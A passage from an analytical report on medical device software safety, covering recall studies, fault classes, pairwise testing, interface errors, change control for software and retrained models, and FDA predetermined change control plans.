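In *Post-Market Surveillance of Software Medical Devices*, Everhart and Stern avoid some of these problems by starting from devices instead of recalls. They studied 13,186 devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2018 in five specialties: cardiology, clinical chemistry, gastroenterology, general hospital, and general and plastic surgery. They classed a device as having software if the word "software" appeared in its public summary. They then checked whether each device had a Class I or Class II recall within two years.

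Of the 2,896 devices with software, 8.1% had such a recall, compared with 3.6% of the 10,290 without. The gap appeared in all five specialties, but its size varied:

| Specialty | Recalled within two years, with software | Without software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General hospital | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Clinical chemistry | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| Cardiovascular | 8.0% | 5.0% |
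| General and plastic surgery | 5.2% | 3.1% |

These results make the one-in-three claim hard to believe. Only 8.1% of software devices had a serious or moderate recall for any reason in two years. The share could be higher over longer periods or in other specialties, but it is unlikely that a third of all software devices had been recalled for software faults alone.

The adverse event reports are less clear. Devices with software averaged 14.5 mandatory reports in two years, compared with 3.5 for devices without software, but the difference was statistically significant in only two specialties. A few devices with very large numbers of reports seem to account for much of the average. In clinical chemistry, the mean for software devices was 68 reports and the standard deviation was 623.

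Everhart and Stern do not conclude that software makes devices less safe. They had no count of devices in use, so a popular glucose meter and a rarely used one each counted as one product. A faulty display or internet connection may also be easier to notice than other defects. Devices with software also tend to be more complicated. An infusion pump has a motor, a battery, sensors and alarms, any of which can cause a recall, while many of the general hospital products without software have few parts that can fail. The comparison included recalls for any cause, so some of the gap probably has nothing to do with code.

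A smaller problem is that the word search could have missed software devices whose summaries never used the word. The researchers describe a manual check in which every device flagged as having software did have it, but that check does not show how many the search missed. Missed devices would have ended up in the comparison group, which would probably make the measured gap too small.

In the study, devices with software had more than twice the recall rate of other devices. All the devices reached the market at least ten years after design controls took effect, so the comparison cannot show what the rate would have been without those controls.

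### How a study could isolate the rule's effect

A better study would begin with a rate, such as software-caused recalls per thousand devices in use. Everhart and Stern recommend adding device identifiers to health insurance claims, which would let future researchers count the devices in use. Researchers studying the 1990s would need manufacturers' old sales records.

Comparing the rate before and after June 1998 would still mix the effect of design controls with those of the reporting rule and the European directive. The study needs a group of firms for which the American rule changed little. Firms that already followed ISO 9001, the general quality standard on which the FDA modelled much of its rule, would be good candidates because that standard already covered design. Researchers could compare their recall rate with that of firms that had no design controls until the FDA required them,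 for several years before and after 1998. If the rule prevented faults, the second group's rate should fall relative to the first group's. The growth of software would largely cancel out if it affected both groups equally. Limiting the second group to firms that did not sell in Europe would remove most of the directive's influence.

The FDA may have collected the information needed to sort the firms. Its inspectors examined design controls throughout the transition year and recorded their findings in the separate reports. Those reports should show which firms were complying before enforcement began.

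Recalls would be a risky outcome to use alone. Firms new to design controls may also have been new to proper complaint handling, and as they got better at it, they would probably have reported more of their faults, so a successful rule could raise their recall count. Reviewers could instead look for software faults in complaint and service files, and judge each fault without knowing which group the firm belonged to.

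The study would also have to be large. If 8.1% of software devices normally have a recall within two years and the rule prevents a quarter of those recalls, researchers would need about 2,500 devices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Everhart and Stern found only 2,896 software devices in five specialties over 11 years.

It would have been simpler to run an experiment in 1997, when the FDA could have begun enforcement a year or two earlier for some randomly chosen firms than for others and compared the faults in the devices the two groups designed. The 2026 rule offers little chance to run one now, because it left the design steps almost unchanged.

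## Which kinds of software fault lead to recalls?

Most of the software faults behind US recalls in the 1980s and 1990s were mistakes in logic or arithmetic, and a code review or short test could have found many of them. Later cases also include faults in which the program did what its designers intended but misled its user. This difference matters for process-based assurance because checking a program against its specification can reveal an arithmetic mistake but not an error in the specification itself.

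### Wallace and Kuhn's 342 recalls

Wallace and Kuhn collected 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997, mainly to find out what had gone wrong in the software. For each recall they had a number, a product name and brief descriptions of the problem and its cause, but they had no access to the manufacturers. They recorded the symptom, such as an alarm that failed to sound, and then tried to infer the fault behind it. For 41 recalls the descriptions had too little detail to do this, which left 342.

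They sorted these into 13 classes and considered how a firm could have prevented or detected each fault. They counted methods that developers apply before testing as prevention, and testing and checks by quality assurance staff as detection. The table gives the main classes, with a typical problem for each.

| Fault class | Share of the 342 | Typical problem | Prevention | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
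| Logic | 43% | Parts of a device interact in a way that allows wrong behaviour | Modelling, simulation, formal methods | Code review, integration and system tests |
| Calculation | 24% | A programmer enters a constant incorrectly | Reading the code against the specified values | Inspection, unit test |
| Change impact | 6% | An update brings back a defect from at least two versions earlier | Version control, analysis of what the change affects | Checking against the original specification, interface test |
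| Data | 5% | Invalid input makes the system fail | Range checks built into the program | Tests with invalid data |
| Requirements | 4% | Nobody specified what should happen in exceptional conditions | Modelling, tracing requirements through to the code | Requirements review, system test |
| Quality assurance | 3% | Nobody reran the tests on modified software | Management oversight, analysis of what the change affects | Checks that the planned process took place |
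| Configuration management | 1% | A programmer revises the wrong master copy | Version-control tools | Confirming the master copy before release |

A unit test checks one routine by itself, while an integration test checks several parts together. Formal methods use mathematics to state what a program must do and prove that it does so. The remaining 14% of faults were omissions, timing errors, wrong starting values, poor connections between components, failures to handle abnormal conditions, and miscellaneous faults, including a typing error in an algorithm that made two devices incompatible.

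The logic faults often involved events that the designers had not considered together. One monitor failed to sound its alarm if a second cartridge in the other slot had picked up a false signal. Another system switched itself to "off" when power returned after a cut, so the operator received false information.

The logic class is so large partly because Wallace and Kuhn put most failures involving two coinciding events there. They could seldom tell from the recall text whether the requirements had ignored the combination, the design had mishandled it, or a programmer had coded a good design wrongly. The 4% for requirements is therefore a minimum. If, hypothetically, a third of the logic faults began as gaps in the requirements, the requirements share would be about 18%.

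The mix of faults also depends on the mix of devices. Radiology equipment accounted for 30% of the 383 recalls, and in 1996 and 1997 it had nine of the 13 calculation faults. Wallace and Kuhn suggest that the complexity of ultrasound and tomography may explain radiology's high numbers. A set of recalls dominated by infusion pumps or phone apps might well have fewer calculation faults and more data entry problems.

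None of the failures in their set killed or seriously injured anyone, so the set apparently leaves out the best-known software accidents of the period, such as those involving the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed patients with massive overdoses in the 1980s. Fu quotes an FDA memo on the manufacturer's plan to correct the machine, which noted an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications and of a software test plan. If faults in requirements are more likely than others to kill, a set without deaths would underrepresent them.

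### What the study can show about design controls

Wallace and Kuhn concluded that firms would gain more from generally accepted good practice than from any "silver bullet". Their list of remedies supports this, since code reading, design review and unit tests appear often. But they chose each remedy already knowing the fault. Nobody gave the original code to reviewers and counted how many of the faults they found, so the study cannot show whether code review would have caught nine in ten miscoded constants or only three in ten.

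Wallace and Kuhn also could not see which methods the firms had used. A firm that never reviewed its code would leave the same recall entry as a firm whose reviewers overlooked a mistake. The quality assurance class is a partial exception, because those descriptions often mention that nobody tested the software after modifying it, but they do not show whether the firm had a procedure requiring the test. Wallace and Kuhn left it to further research to explain why the accepted practices failed, if firms did use them.

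The study's dates are a second limit. Design controls were compulsory for at most the last seven months of the 15 years, and the designs of most products recalled in those months must predate the rule. The study can therefore show what compulsory design controls might catch, but not what they missed. For the same reason, the 43% and 24% should not be taken as describing the faults that get through a modern development process. If reviews and unit tests work as Wallace and Kuhn expected, calculation faults should have become rarer since then, and requirements faults should make up a larger share of those that remain.

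### How many conditions does it take to trigger a fault?

Wallace and Kuhn also examined how hard the faults would have been to find by testing. Only 109 of the 342 descriptions had enough detail to judge this. Many of the other 233 gave the cause simply as "software error".

Some faults occurred under a single condition. One device let users set the carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit without warning them, so a single test with too high a value would have exposed the problem. Other faults occurred only when two conditions were present. One pump's display stopped updating if someone gave a bolus (a single extra dose) while the pump was in body-weight mode. A ventilator could fail if its altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

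Only three of the 109 faults required more than two conditions to trigger them. The most complicated required four: the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time setting, and the battery was charged. The other 106 faults, or 97%, should have shown up if the manufacturers had tested every pair of settings. Wallace and Kuhn give the figure as 98%, which would require 107 faults.

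Testing every pair takes much less work than testing every combination. Suppose a pump has three settings with two options each. There are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Bolus | Body-weight mode | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | Off | Mains |
| 2 | No | On | Battery |
| 3 | Yes | Off | Battery |
| 4 | Yes | On | Mains |

Every pair of columns includes all four combinations of their options. Test 4 would reveal a fault that occurs only during a bolus in body-weight mode. If the fault also occurred only on battery power, none of the four tests would reveal it.

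The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of settings. Wallace and Kuhn give the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible settings, which makes 10^20 combinations, too many to test. There are only 19,000 pairs of settings to cover, because there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to choose two inputs and 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of settings for each choice. Every test sets all 20 inputs and therefore covers 190 pairs at once. At least 100 tests are needed, because any two inputs have 100 combinations between them. A method that Wallace and Kuhn cite covers all the pairs in about 180 tests, which most development budgets would allow.

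This is a strong argument for pairwise testing as a low-effort minimum, but firms would still need other tests. The 180 tests can cover at most 18% of the combinations of any three inputs and 1.8% of the combinations of any four. Testers also have to choose the right settings. If they had tried the ventilator only at flows of 3, 5 and 10 litres a minute, they would have covered every pair on their list without triggering the fault. They also have to know what the device should do, because a tester who wrongly believes an alarm should stay silent will record its silence as a pass.

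The 97% is also less certain than it looks. It covers only faults that someone discovered in use and described clearly, and faults with simple triggers are easier to discover and describe. If all 233 of the vaguely described faults needed three or more conditions, pairs of conditions would have been enough for only 31% of all the faults. That is an extreme assumption, but the recall text doesn't rule it out.

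Sometimes the trigger is prolonged use rather than a particular setting. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) lists a 2020 recall involving an insulin pump whose handheld controller could start processing data slowly after about two months of use. A tester could try every pair of settings on a new controller and never see this. Finding it before release would have required someone to think of specifying a test that ran for months or simulated months of stored data.

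### Faults in the user interface

Wallace and Kuhn have no fault class specifically for screens that mislead users. They recorded a display problem as the main symptom in 8% of the 383 recalls, but a display problem could be either a confusing label or a program showing the wrong patient's name. In several later cases, some of them fatal, the main problem was how people entered numbers and read them back.

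Fu's 2011 review describes infusion pumps whose software misread a dose of 20 mL as 200 mL. The cause was key bounce, in which a key's metal contacts touch more than once during a single press. Software that does not filter out the extra contacts may register a second zero. Fu links this fault to overdoses that injured or killed patients.

The filter can cause the opposite error. *A Use Error Taxonomy for Improving Human-Machine Interface Design in Medical Devices* describes a nurse who quickly types 22.3 and a device that registers 0.3 because it treats the first two key presses as bounce. A requirement to "filter out key bounce" would permit either error. Engineers need to specify how long the program should ignore repeated presses, which requires measuring how fast experienced nurses type.

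In another of Fu's cases, a firm recalled a software card for programming an implanted drug pump because the screen labelled the fields for hours and minutes ambiguously. A health care professional had set the interval between doses to 20 minutes instead of 20 hours, and the pump, working as programmed, delivered the drug at 60 times the intended rate. The patient passed out while driving, crashed, and later died after the family withdrew life support.

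Recalls for misleading interfaces involve many kinds of device. UXPA Magazine's *Total Recall* describes a 2008 recall of an ultrasound system whose graphics led users to confuse the patient's left and right sides. *Extending STPA to Improve the Analysis of User Interface Software* (Masci, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites a diabetes app recalled in 2015. Turning the phone on its side reset the recommended insulin dose, so users could receive an unsafe amount without realising it. A tester could have found this fault by turning the phone, whether it came from a programming slip or, as is also possible, from a requirement that never mentioned rotation.

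*Using the FDA MAUDE and Medical Device Recall Databases* (Liebel, Daugherty and colleagues, 2020) examines which user errors are most common with infusion pumps. The researchers searched the FDA's adverse event reports for the category "Use of Device Problem" and kept the 65 reports with enough detail. In 39 of them (60%), the error involved entering a dose or flow rate. In one, a nurse set 25 millilitres an hour instead of 25 micrograms an hour, giving the patient ten times the intended dose. The researchers note that the pump performed as intended. The 60% is a rough guide because the sample is small and came from a single category that the FDA applies inconsistently.

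Faults of this sort can be hard to find in recall statistics. Liebel and colleagues advise anyone looking for use-related recalls to check the code "device design" and read the text of recalls coded "other". They cite a pump that malfunctioned and sounded an alarm, which the user cleared before carrying on. The FDA coded that recall "other". The recall of the insulin controller that slowed down after two months is coded "device design", although the problem was in its data processing.

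The public recall codes for software are broad. Among the recalls of software-related devices that Chen and colleagues analysed, 32% had the code "software design", and all the software codes together made up about 39%. Alemzadeh and colleagues, in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures*, classified later recalls by the defective component, which also puts every software fault in one group. It is therefore hard to update Wallace and Kuhn's percentages from the public codes.

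Researchers have also looked for interface faults directly in devices on sale. In *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*, Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues built mathematical models of nine commercial devices from six manufacturers and identified 30 design issues, all of which could lead users to make errors with clinical consequences. The study shows that marketed devices can have such faults and that outsiders can find them without waiting for an injury, but nine devices are too small a sample to establish how common the faults are.

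Masci and colleagues cite Simone's analysis of recall records, *Software-related recalls* (2013). Masci and Thimbleby later worked with Zhang and Jones of the FDA on *User Interface Software Errors in Medical Devices* (2019), which covers US recall data on interface faults alone.

Few of the most serious infusion pump recalls have been attributed to interface faults. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* found 72 direct causes, of which 45 were hardware failures, 17 were software failures such as unexpected shutdowns, and four were problems with the control interface. Class I recalls may understate the role of the interface, however. A hospital can easily blame the pump when a part breaks, but it may blame the nurse when a dose is ten times too high, and then nobody has a reason to recall the pump.

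### Badly performed checks and wrong specifications

One way to judge what a fault implies about design controls is to ask whether the harm would have happened even if the program had fully matched its written specification. If not, the specification was sound, and the firm's reviews and tests were either missing or inadequate. If so, more careful verification would not have helped.

Fu describes an infusion pump that shut down because of a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The patient received too little of the drug, pressure rose inside the skull, and brain death followed. Such a shutdown would violate any plausible specification for the pump. Established methods such as static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, can find these errors. Fu also recommends languages such as Ada, which detect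 more mistakes automatically than the widely used C. A recall for a buffer overflow is therefore evidence that a firm did a known step badly or left it out.

If the specification for entering hours and minutes called only for two number fields, however, the program would pass verification, and the firm would have had to notice the problem during validation or risk analysis. Fu reports a belief that some pump manufacturers base their requirements mostly on conversations with physicians, although nurses are the main operators. Such a firm could have a complete, signed set of requirements that left out the problems nurses face.

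A specification can also omit how products interact. In one of Fu's examples, images from one company's CT scanner appeared as mirror images in another company's viewing software. The viewing software's vendor attributed the problem to the interface between the two. Each product might have met its own specification. *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture* (2025) describes a more recent case, in which an iPhone app for controlling an insulin pump drained the pump's battery and the pump shut down early. There were 224 reported injuries, although the software life-cycle standard IEC 62304 had existed for years. Tests of the app that did not also monitor the pump's battery could have missed the problem.

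Risk analysis is supposed to find gaps like these, but it can miss them even when people do it properly. Masci, Zhang and colleagues re-examined an experimental radiotherapy system called Gantry-2, which another team had already analysed with STPA, an established method for finding hazards in complex systems. They used the same design documents but added a list of prompts about interface design, such as whether similar events produce the same feedback everywhere. They found every interface problem the first team had reported, plus new ones. For example, the main console warned that the patient was not ready, but the remote console did not, so an operator there might start treatment too soon. The researchers were testing their own method and could compare their results with the earlier ones, so an independent trial might show a smaller benefit. Still, an inspector who checked only that the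 firm had done a risk analysis would have accepted the first one.

Researchers disagree about how often the specification is to blame. Fu attributes problems in medical device software largely to a failure to apply known engineering methods, especially in specifying requirements and studying how people use the device. Wallace and Kuhn classified only 4% of faults as requirements faults. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Wallace and Kuhn counted doubtful cases as logic faults and studied recalls that involved no deaths, while Fu drew on accident reports and the views of software engineers and did not count faults. We can say only that 4% is too low and that nobody has a reliable figure to replace it.

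Mathematical proof helps with only part of the problem. Fu recommends writing precise specifications into the code so that a tool can check the program against them, and names SPARK Ada as one system that supports this. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) applies it to a prototype user interface for the T34, a syringe driver. *Unreliable numbers* notes that engineers very rarely apply formal methods to user interfaces, so the program that handles a number may be correct while the interface that supplied it is faulty. A proof can show that the pump will give a dose every 20 minutes when the screen is set to 20 minutes, but not that the nurse meant minutes, unless someone has first turned that concern into a requirement.

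The table applies this distinction to the main types of fault. Its second column gives a judgement about the usual case, since few recall entries include the specification.

| Fault type | Was the specification sound? | Step meant to catch the fault | What the records suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation error | Usually, though the formula itself can be wrong | Code review and unit tests | 24% of Wallace and Kuhn's faults; known methods should catch most of them |
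| Programming error, such as a buffer overflow | Yes | Code review, static analysis and testing | At least one death in Fu's cases; a sign of a missing or weak check |
| Wrong behaviour when two conditions coincide | Often impossible to tell | Design review, integration and system tests | 106 of 109 well-described faults needed no more than two conditions |
| Fault that appears only after long use | Often silent | Long-running or simulated-time tests | An insulin pump controller slowed after two months; short tests would miss this |
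| Fault introduced by a change | Usually | Change control and regression tests | 6% by fault class, but changes can introduce faults of almost every other class too |
| Skipped test or wrong version | Yes | Quality assurance checks and version control | 3% and 1%; the clearest cases of a step not carried out |
| Missing or wrong requirement | No | Requirements review and risk analysis | 4% at the very least; later tests can pass because they check the wrong thing |
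| Misleading screen or data entry | Often wrong or silent | Validation with real users, and risk analysis | 39 of 65 pump use errors involved entering a dose or rate; recall codes often hide the cause |
| Unexpected interaction between products | Often silent | Interface analysis and tests of the products together | Mirrored CT images and a drained insulin pump; separate tests of each product may all pass |

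## Why do software changes cause recalls, and what follows for retrained models?

The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer introduced the defect when changing the software after its first production and distribution.

The 79% shows that a firm that tested its first release thoroughly and its updates lightly would have been careless at the stage when most of these faults arose. It does not show that changing software is riskier than writing it, because a successful product may have many updates, and the FDA did not report how many changes manufacturers made in those years. Suppose a firm releases a monitor and then updates it 12 times, and each of the 13 versions is equally likely to introduce a serious fault. Updates would then account for 12 of every 13 faults, or 92%, because there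 are more of them.

Wallace and Kuhn's 6% for "change impact" faults can't be compared with the FDA's figure, because they sorted faults by the kind of mistake, while the FDA asked when the mistake entered the product. If a programmer mistypes a constant during an update, Wallace and Kuhn would count it as a calculation fault, and the FDA would count it as a defect due to a change.

### Why a later figure is only 7.6%

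Judging by the FDA's root-cause codes, changes now seem to cause very few software recalls. Chen and colleagues compiled the codes to compare AI-enabled devices with others. Of the 3,715 recalls with a software code, they found 157 coded "software design change" and 126 coded "software change control", a total of 283, or 7.6%.

But another 3,103 recalls are coded "software design", which covers flaws in the first release as well as flaws introduced by later updates. The 2025 recall of cardiology monitoring software, described earlier, has this code even though the manufacturer blamed an update. Changes would account for 91% of software recalls if every "software design" recall came from an update, and 7.6% if none did. The old figure of 79% is within that range, so we can't tell from the codes whether the share has fallen.

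The two datasets also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues included only devices with 510(k) clearance, and they probably counted products, not recall events. To find the current share, someone would have to check, for each recall, whether the first version on sale already had the fault.

### How change control works

The FDA warns that because software is easy to change, managers may think it needs less control than hardware. The people who make a change may also never have worked on the original program. The agency therefore advises firms to treat each change to an approved product as a small development project with its own tests.

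In the earlier example, an engineer makes an infusion pump's monitoring routine run less often to save battery power. Suppose the routine counts motor turns four times a second and the engineer wants it to count once every two seconds, but the pump must still stop within one second of an overdose.

The engineer starts with an impact analysis, searching the requirements, design documents, code and tests for everything that depends on how often the routine runs. The overdose stop obviously does, and so might a blockage alarm that another programmer added later using the same count.

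The engineer relies on traceability to find such connections. This means recorded links from each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, the code that implements that part and the test that checks the code. The FDA also recommends links to the risk analysis. The links from the monitoring routine lead back to the one-second limit and forward to the test with a runaway motor. If the other programmer never recorded that the blockage alarm uses the count, the engineer will probably overlook that connection.

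The firm then tests the change and reruns some earlier tests as regression tests. A runaway motor can now run for up to two seconds before the software detects it, so the pump fails a test it used to pass, and the engineer has to find another way to save power. Nobody repeats the blockage test, because nobody knows it is relevant. Repeating every test would solve this, but it takes longer, and the firm can do it only if it kept the old tests and their results.

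Finally, the firm decides whether it needs the FDA's permission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the general rule that a manufacturer must make a new submission if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The firm makes the initial judgement based on its impact analysis, so an engineer who misses a connection may cause the firm to skip both a test and a submission.

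### An app update that drained insulin pumps

In February 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of t:connect, the iPhone app behind the 224 reported injuries mentioned earlier. The app displays information from the firm's t:slim X2 insulin pump and gives users limited control of it. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system would restart it each time. The resulting extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery, and the pump would then shut down earlier than its user expected and stop delivering insulin.

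The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app, and the FDA put it in Class I. No deaths were reported. Tandem's own count, published in the trade magazine 24x7, was 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations. The FDA's figure was 224, and the difference may come from what each counted as confirmed.

Tandem's first correction did not end the problem. In March it asked customers to install version 2.7.1. In August it warned them that their batteries might still be draining, and on 20 August it released version 2.8.2. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), Tandem wrote again on 9 October, almost eight months after the faulty update, telling customers to delete the app and reinstall version 2.8.2.

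The FDA coded the cause as "software design change". Neither FDA page explains what Tandem had changed, why the app crashed or which tests the firm had run, so outsiders cannot tell which step of change control failed. The case does show that a change to one part of a system can affect another. The app crashed, Apple's software restarted it, and the pump lost power. An impact analysis limited to the app's own code might have found only that the app closes and reopens, which sounds minor. Testers would probably have had to run the app with a real pump for hours and watch the battery level to find the fault.

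The instruction to delete the app suggests that something an earlier version had stored on the phone was still causing trouble. If that guess is right, tests on a newly set-up phone would have missed the remaining problem.

### Why retraining has no local effects

The FDA's advice on regression testing assumes that engineers can work out which unchanged parts of a program are vulnerable to a change. In ordinary code they often can, because one routine affects another only through a connection such as shared data, memory or timing. Even the drained insulin pump had a chain of causes that engineers could trace once they knew where to look.

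A machine-learning model cannot be divided this way. Its behaviour depends on weights, numbers that a training program adjusts to improve the model's answers on a set of examples. For example, a very simple model that looks for lesions on scans might give each possible lesion a score of 3 × brightness + 2 × size and flag any score of 30 or more. The model misses small, bright lesions, so the firm retrains it with more examples of them, and the formula becomes 4 × brightness + 1 × size.

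| Lesion | Brightness | Size | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and bright | 7 | 3 | 27 (missed) | 31 (flagged) |
| Large and faint | 4 | 10 | 32 (flagged) | 26 (missed) |

The firm's fix for the first lesion made the model get the second one wrong, because the same two weights decide every case. A real image model may have millions of weights, and retraining can change all of them. Engineers cannot trace the requirement to flag large, faint lesions to a particular group of weights and confirm that those weights are unchanged, so in an impact analysis they would have to conclude that any answer might have changed.

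Some changes to a model are safer than others. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 28 can add flags but never remove one, so the firm knows to look for extra false alarms. A firm can also freeze most of the weights when retraining, or keep the old model for certain patients. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that manufacturers generally lock models after authorisation, so the models do not learn from new patients between updates, although their accuracy can still fall as patients and equipment change.

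### A higher score can hide broken cases

Suppose a firm tests an old and a new model on the same 1,000 scans. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 920. The new model looks like a modest improvement, until one compares the answers scan by scan:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
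| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new model fixes 50 cases and breaks 30. The overall scores would be the same if it had fixed 20 and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 80.

In ordinary regression testing, a program that failed 30 tests it used to pass would not be ready for release. Applying that rule to the retrained model would protect 30 patients but leave another 50 with wrong answers. This would do more harm than good if all the errors were equally serious. But if the 50 corrected errors are false alarms and the 30 new ones are missed strokes, the old model is probably safer.

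The new errors may also be concentrated in one group. Say 100 of the scans came from one make of scanner, and the old model got 90 of those right. If all 30 broken cases are in this group and all 50 fixes are outside it, accuracy on these scans falls from 90% to 60%, while accuracy on the other scans rises from 90% to about 96%. A hospital with that make of scanner would be much worse off after the update.

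A significance test would not show this. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two models on the same cases, uses only the 80 cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time. Most researchers would therefore correctly call the improvement in average accuracy significant.

Finding the broken cases takes little work, since the firm already has both sets of answers. It can list the 30 scans, ask doctors how much harm each error could do, and look for anything the scans have in common. This works only for the kinds of cases in the test set. If a condition affects one patient in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen scans will include no example of it.

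### Predetermined change control plans

Under the ordinary rule, a firm that retrains its model every few months might need a new submission each time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* attributes this difficulty to the FDA's practice of evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same. In 2019 the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan to address this. In the plan, which is part of a submission for the device, the manufacturer describes future changes. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the firm can make those changes without a new submission.

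The current guidance is the August 2025 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which replaced the December 2024 edition. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance the firm expects from it.
- A modification protocol, which explains how the firm will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, with the criteria for passing fixed in advance.
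- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the firm will control the risks.

As the FDA described the policy in 2024, a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the firm can verify and validate. A firm might plan to retrain its model on new data from the same patient population, allow the device to accept images from another make of scanner, or improve performance in a group the device already covers. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The firm should also state how often it expects to make them, whether they will be automatic, and whether every customer will get the same version.

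The protocol deals sensibly with the loss of traceability by having the firm link each planned change to a test of the whole model instead of to particular lines of code. The firm also keeps the test data separate from the training data. If the new model fails the agreed criteria and the firm releases it anyway, the device generally becomes illegal to sell.

The FDA authorises the update method before the new model exists. The firm then produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own quality system. If the firm later submits a different change, the FDA will want a summary of the earlier updates but does not intend to review their adequacy again. Each update therefore depends on process-based assurance, because the regulator relies on the firm to collect product evidence properly and act on it.

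A plan's criteria determine whether it would catch the 30 broken cases. If the plan required only that accuracy not fall, the new model would pass. It would fail if the plan allowed no more than ten newly missed lesions, or no drop of more than three percentage points on any make of scanner.

Firms may also start using language models to judge which version of a product is better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on these plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI suggests that firms could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, but it does not specify what evidence they need for an update that a language model selected.

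The EU's AI Act has a similar exception, which lets a provider avoid a new assessment for changes it defined during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform of EU device law would also add change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that these plans cover only changes a firm can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI. The same limit applies in the United States, and a regulator probably could not remove it without authorising changes that nobody has described.

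### How many devices have a plan, and do the plans work?

Few devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for plans among 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 devices (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 72% of the devices with plans, public documents covered all three parts of the plan and the firm's arrangements for notifying users.

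Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a higher rate for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had a plan. Both counts could be right only if the other two years produced only 15 plans in total, so the researchers may have defined a plan differently. Even at the higher rate, five in six new devices had no plan.

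There is little public evidence on how well the plans work. One published case is Fibresolve, software that uses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, compared the original version with an update made under its plan. The update adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers ran both versions on data from the 300 patients whose scans had supported the original authorisation.

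Their percentages imply that the old version was right about 222 patients and the new one about 228. The versions agreed on 290 patients and differed on ten, so a net gain of six means the update fixed eight cases and broke two. This is a much better ratio than 50 to 30, but with so few changed answers it could be luck. McNemar's test on eight against two gives a p-value of about 0.11. The researchers report a p-value of 1.00, apparently because they compared how many patients each version flagged (63 for both) rather than how many it got right.

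The design also limited what could go wrong. The software used the old model for 29 patients with no lung capacity measurement, so their results could not change.

The plan's criteria were fairly loose. The update passed the comparison if the data ruled out a drop of ten percentage points in either sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags) or specificity (the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag). If the new version had missed three more of the 83 patients with the disease and changed nothing else, its sensitivity would have fallen by 3.6 points and it would still have passed the comparison, though it might have failed a separate requirement that sensitivity be significantly above 30%.

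Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because any difference must come from the software. But a firm that tests many versions on the same 300 people may eventually choose one that happens to work well on them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new, independent validation. A test on patients from other hospitals would better estimate how many cases the update fixes and how many it breaks.

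## How often do serious software faults coexist with complete paperwork?

The FDA's public data cannot show how often a serious software fault coexists with complete paperwork. The recall database lists faults but does not show whether the firm's design file was complete. The inspection data show where investigators found gaps in firms' records, but not which devices had faults. Researchers have linked inspections to later recalls for whole factories. They found that inspection results predict recalls fairly reliably on an investigator's first visit and less reliably after that.

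### The table that would answer the question

A proper answer would require sorting a large set of software devices by whether their design records were complete when they went on sale and whether they turned out to have a serious fault. The table shows this for 1,000 devices, using invented numbers. In this example, 100 devices have a serious fault, and an audit of the records passes 95% of the sound devices and 90% of the faulty ones.

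| | Passed the audit | Failed the audit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No serious fault | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

Before the audit, each device has a 10% chance of a serious fault. Of the 945 devices that pass, 90 have one, so passing lowers the chance only to 9.5%. Failing changes the chance more, raising it to 18%, because 10 of the 55 devices that fail have a serious fault.

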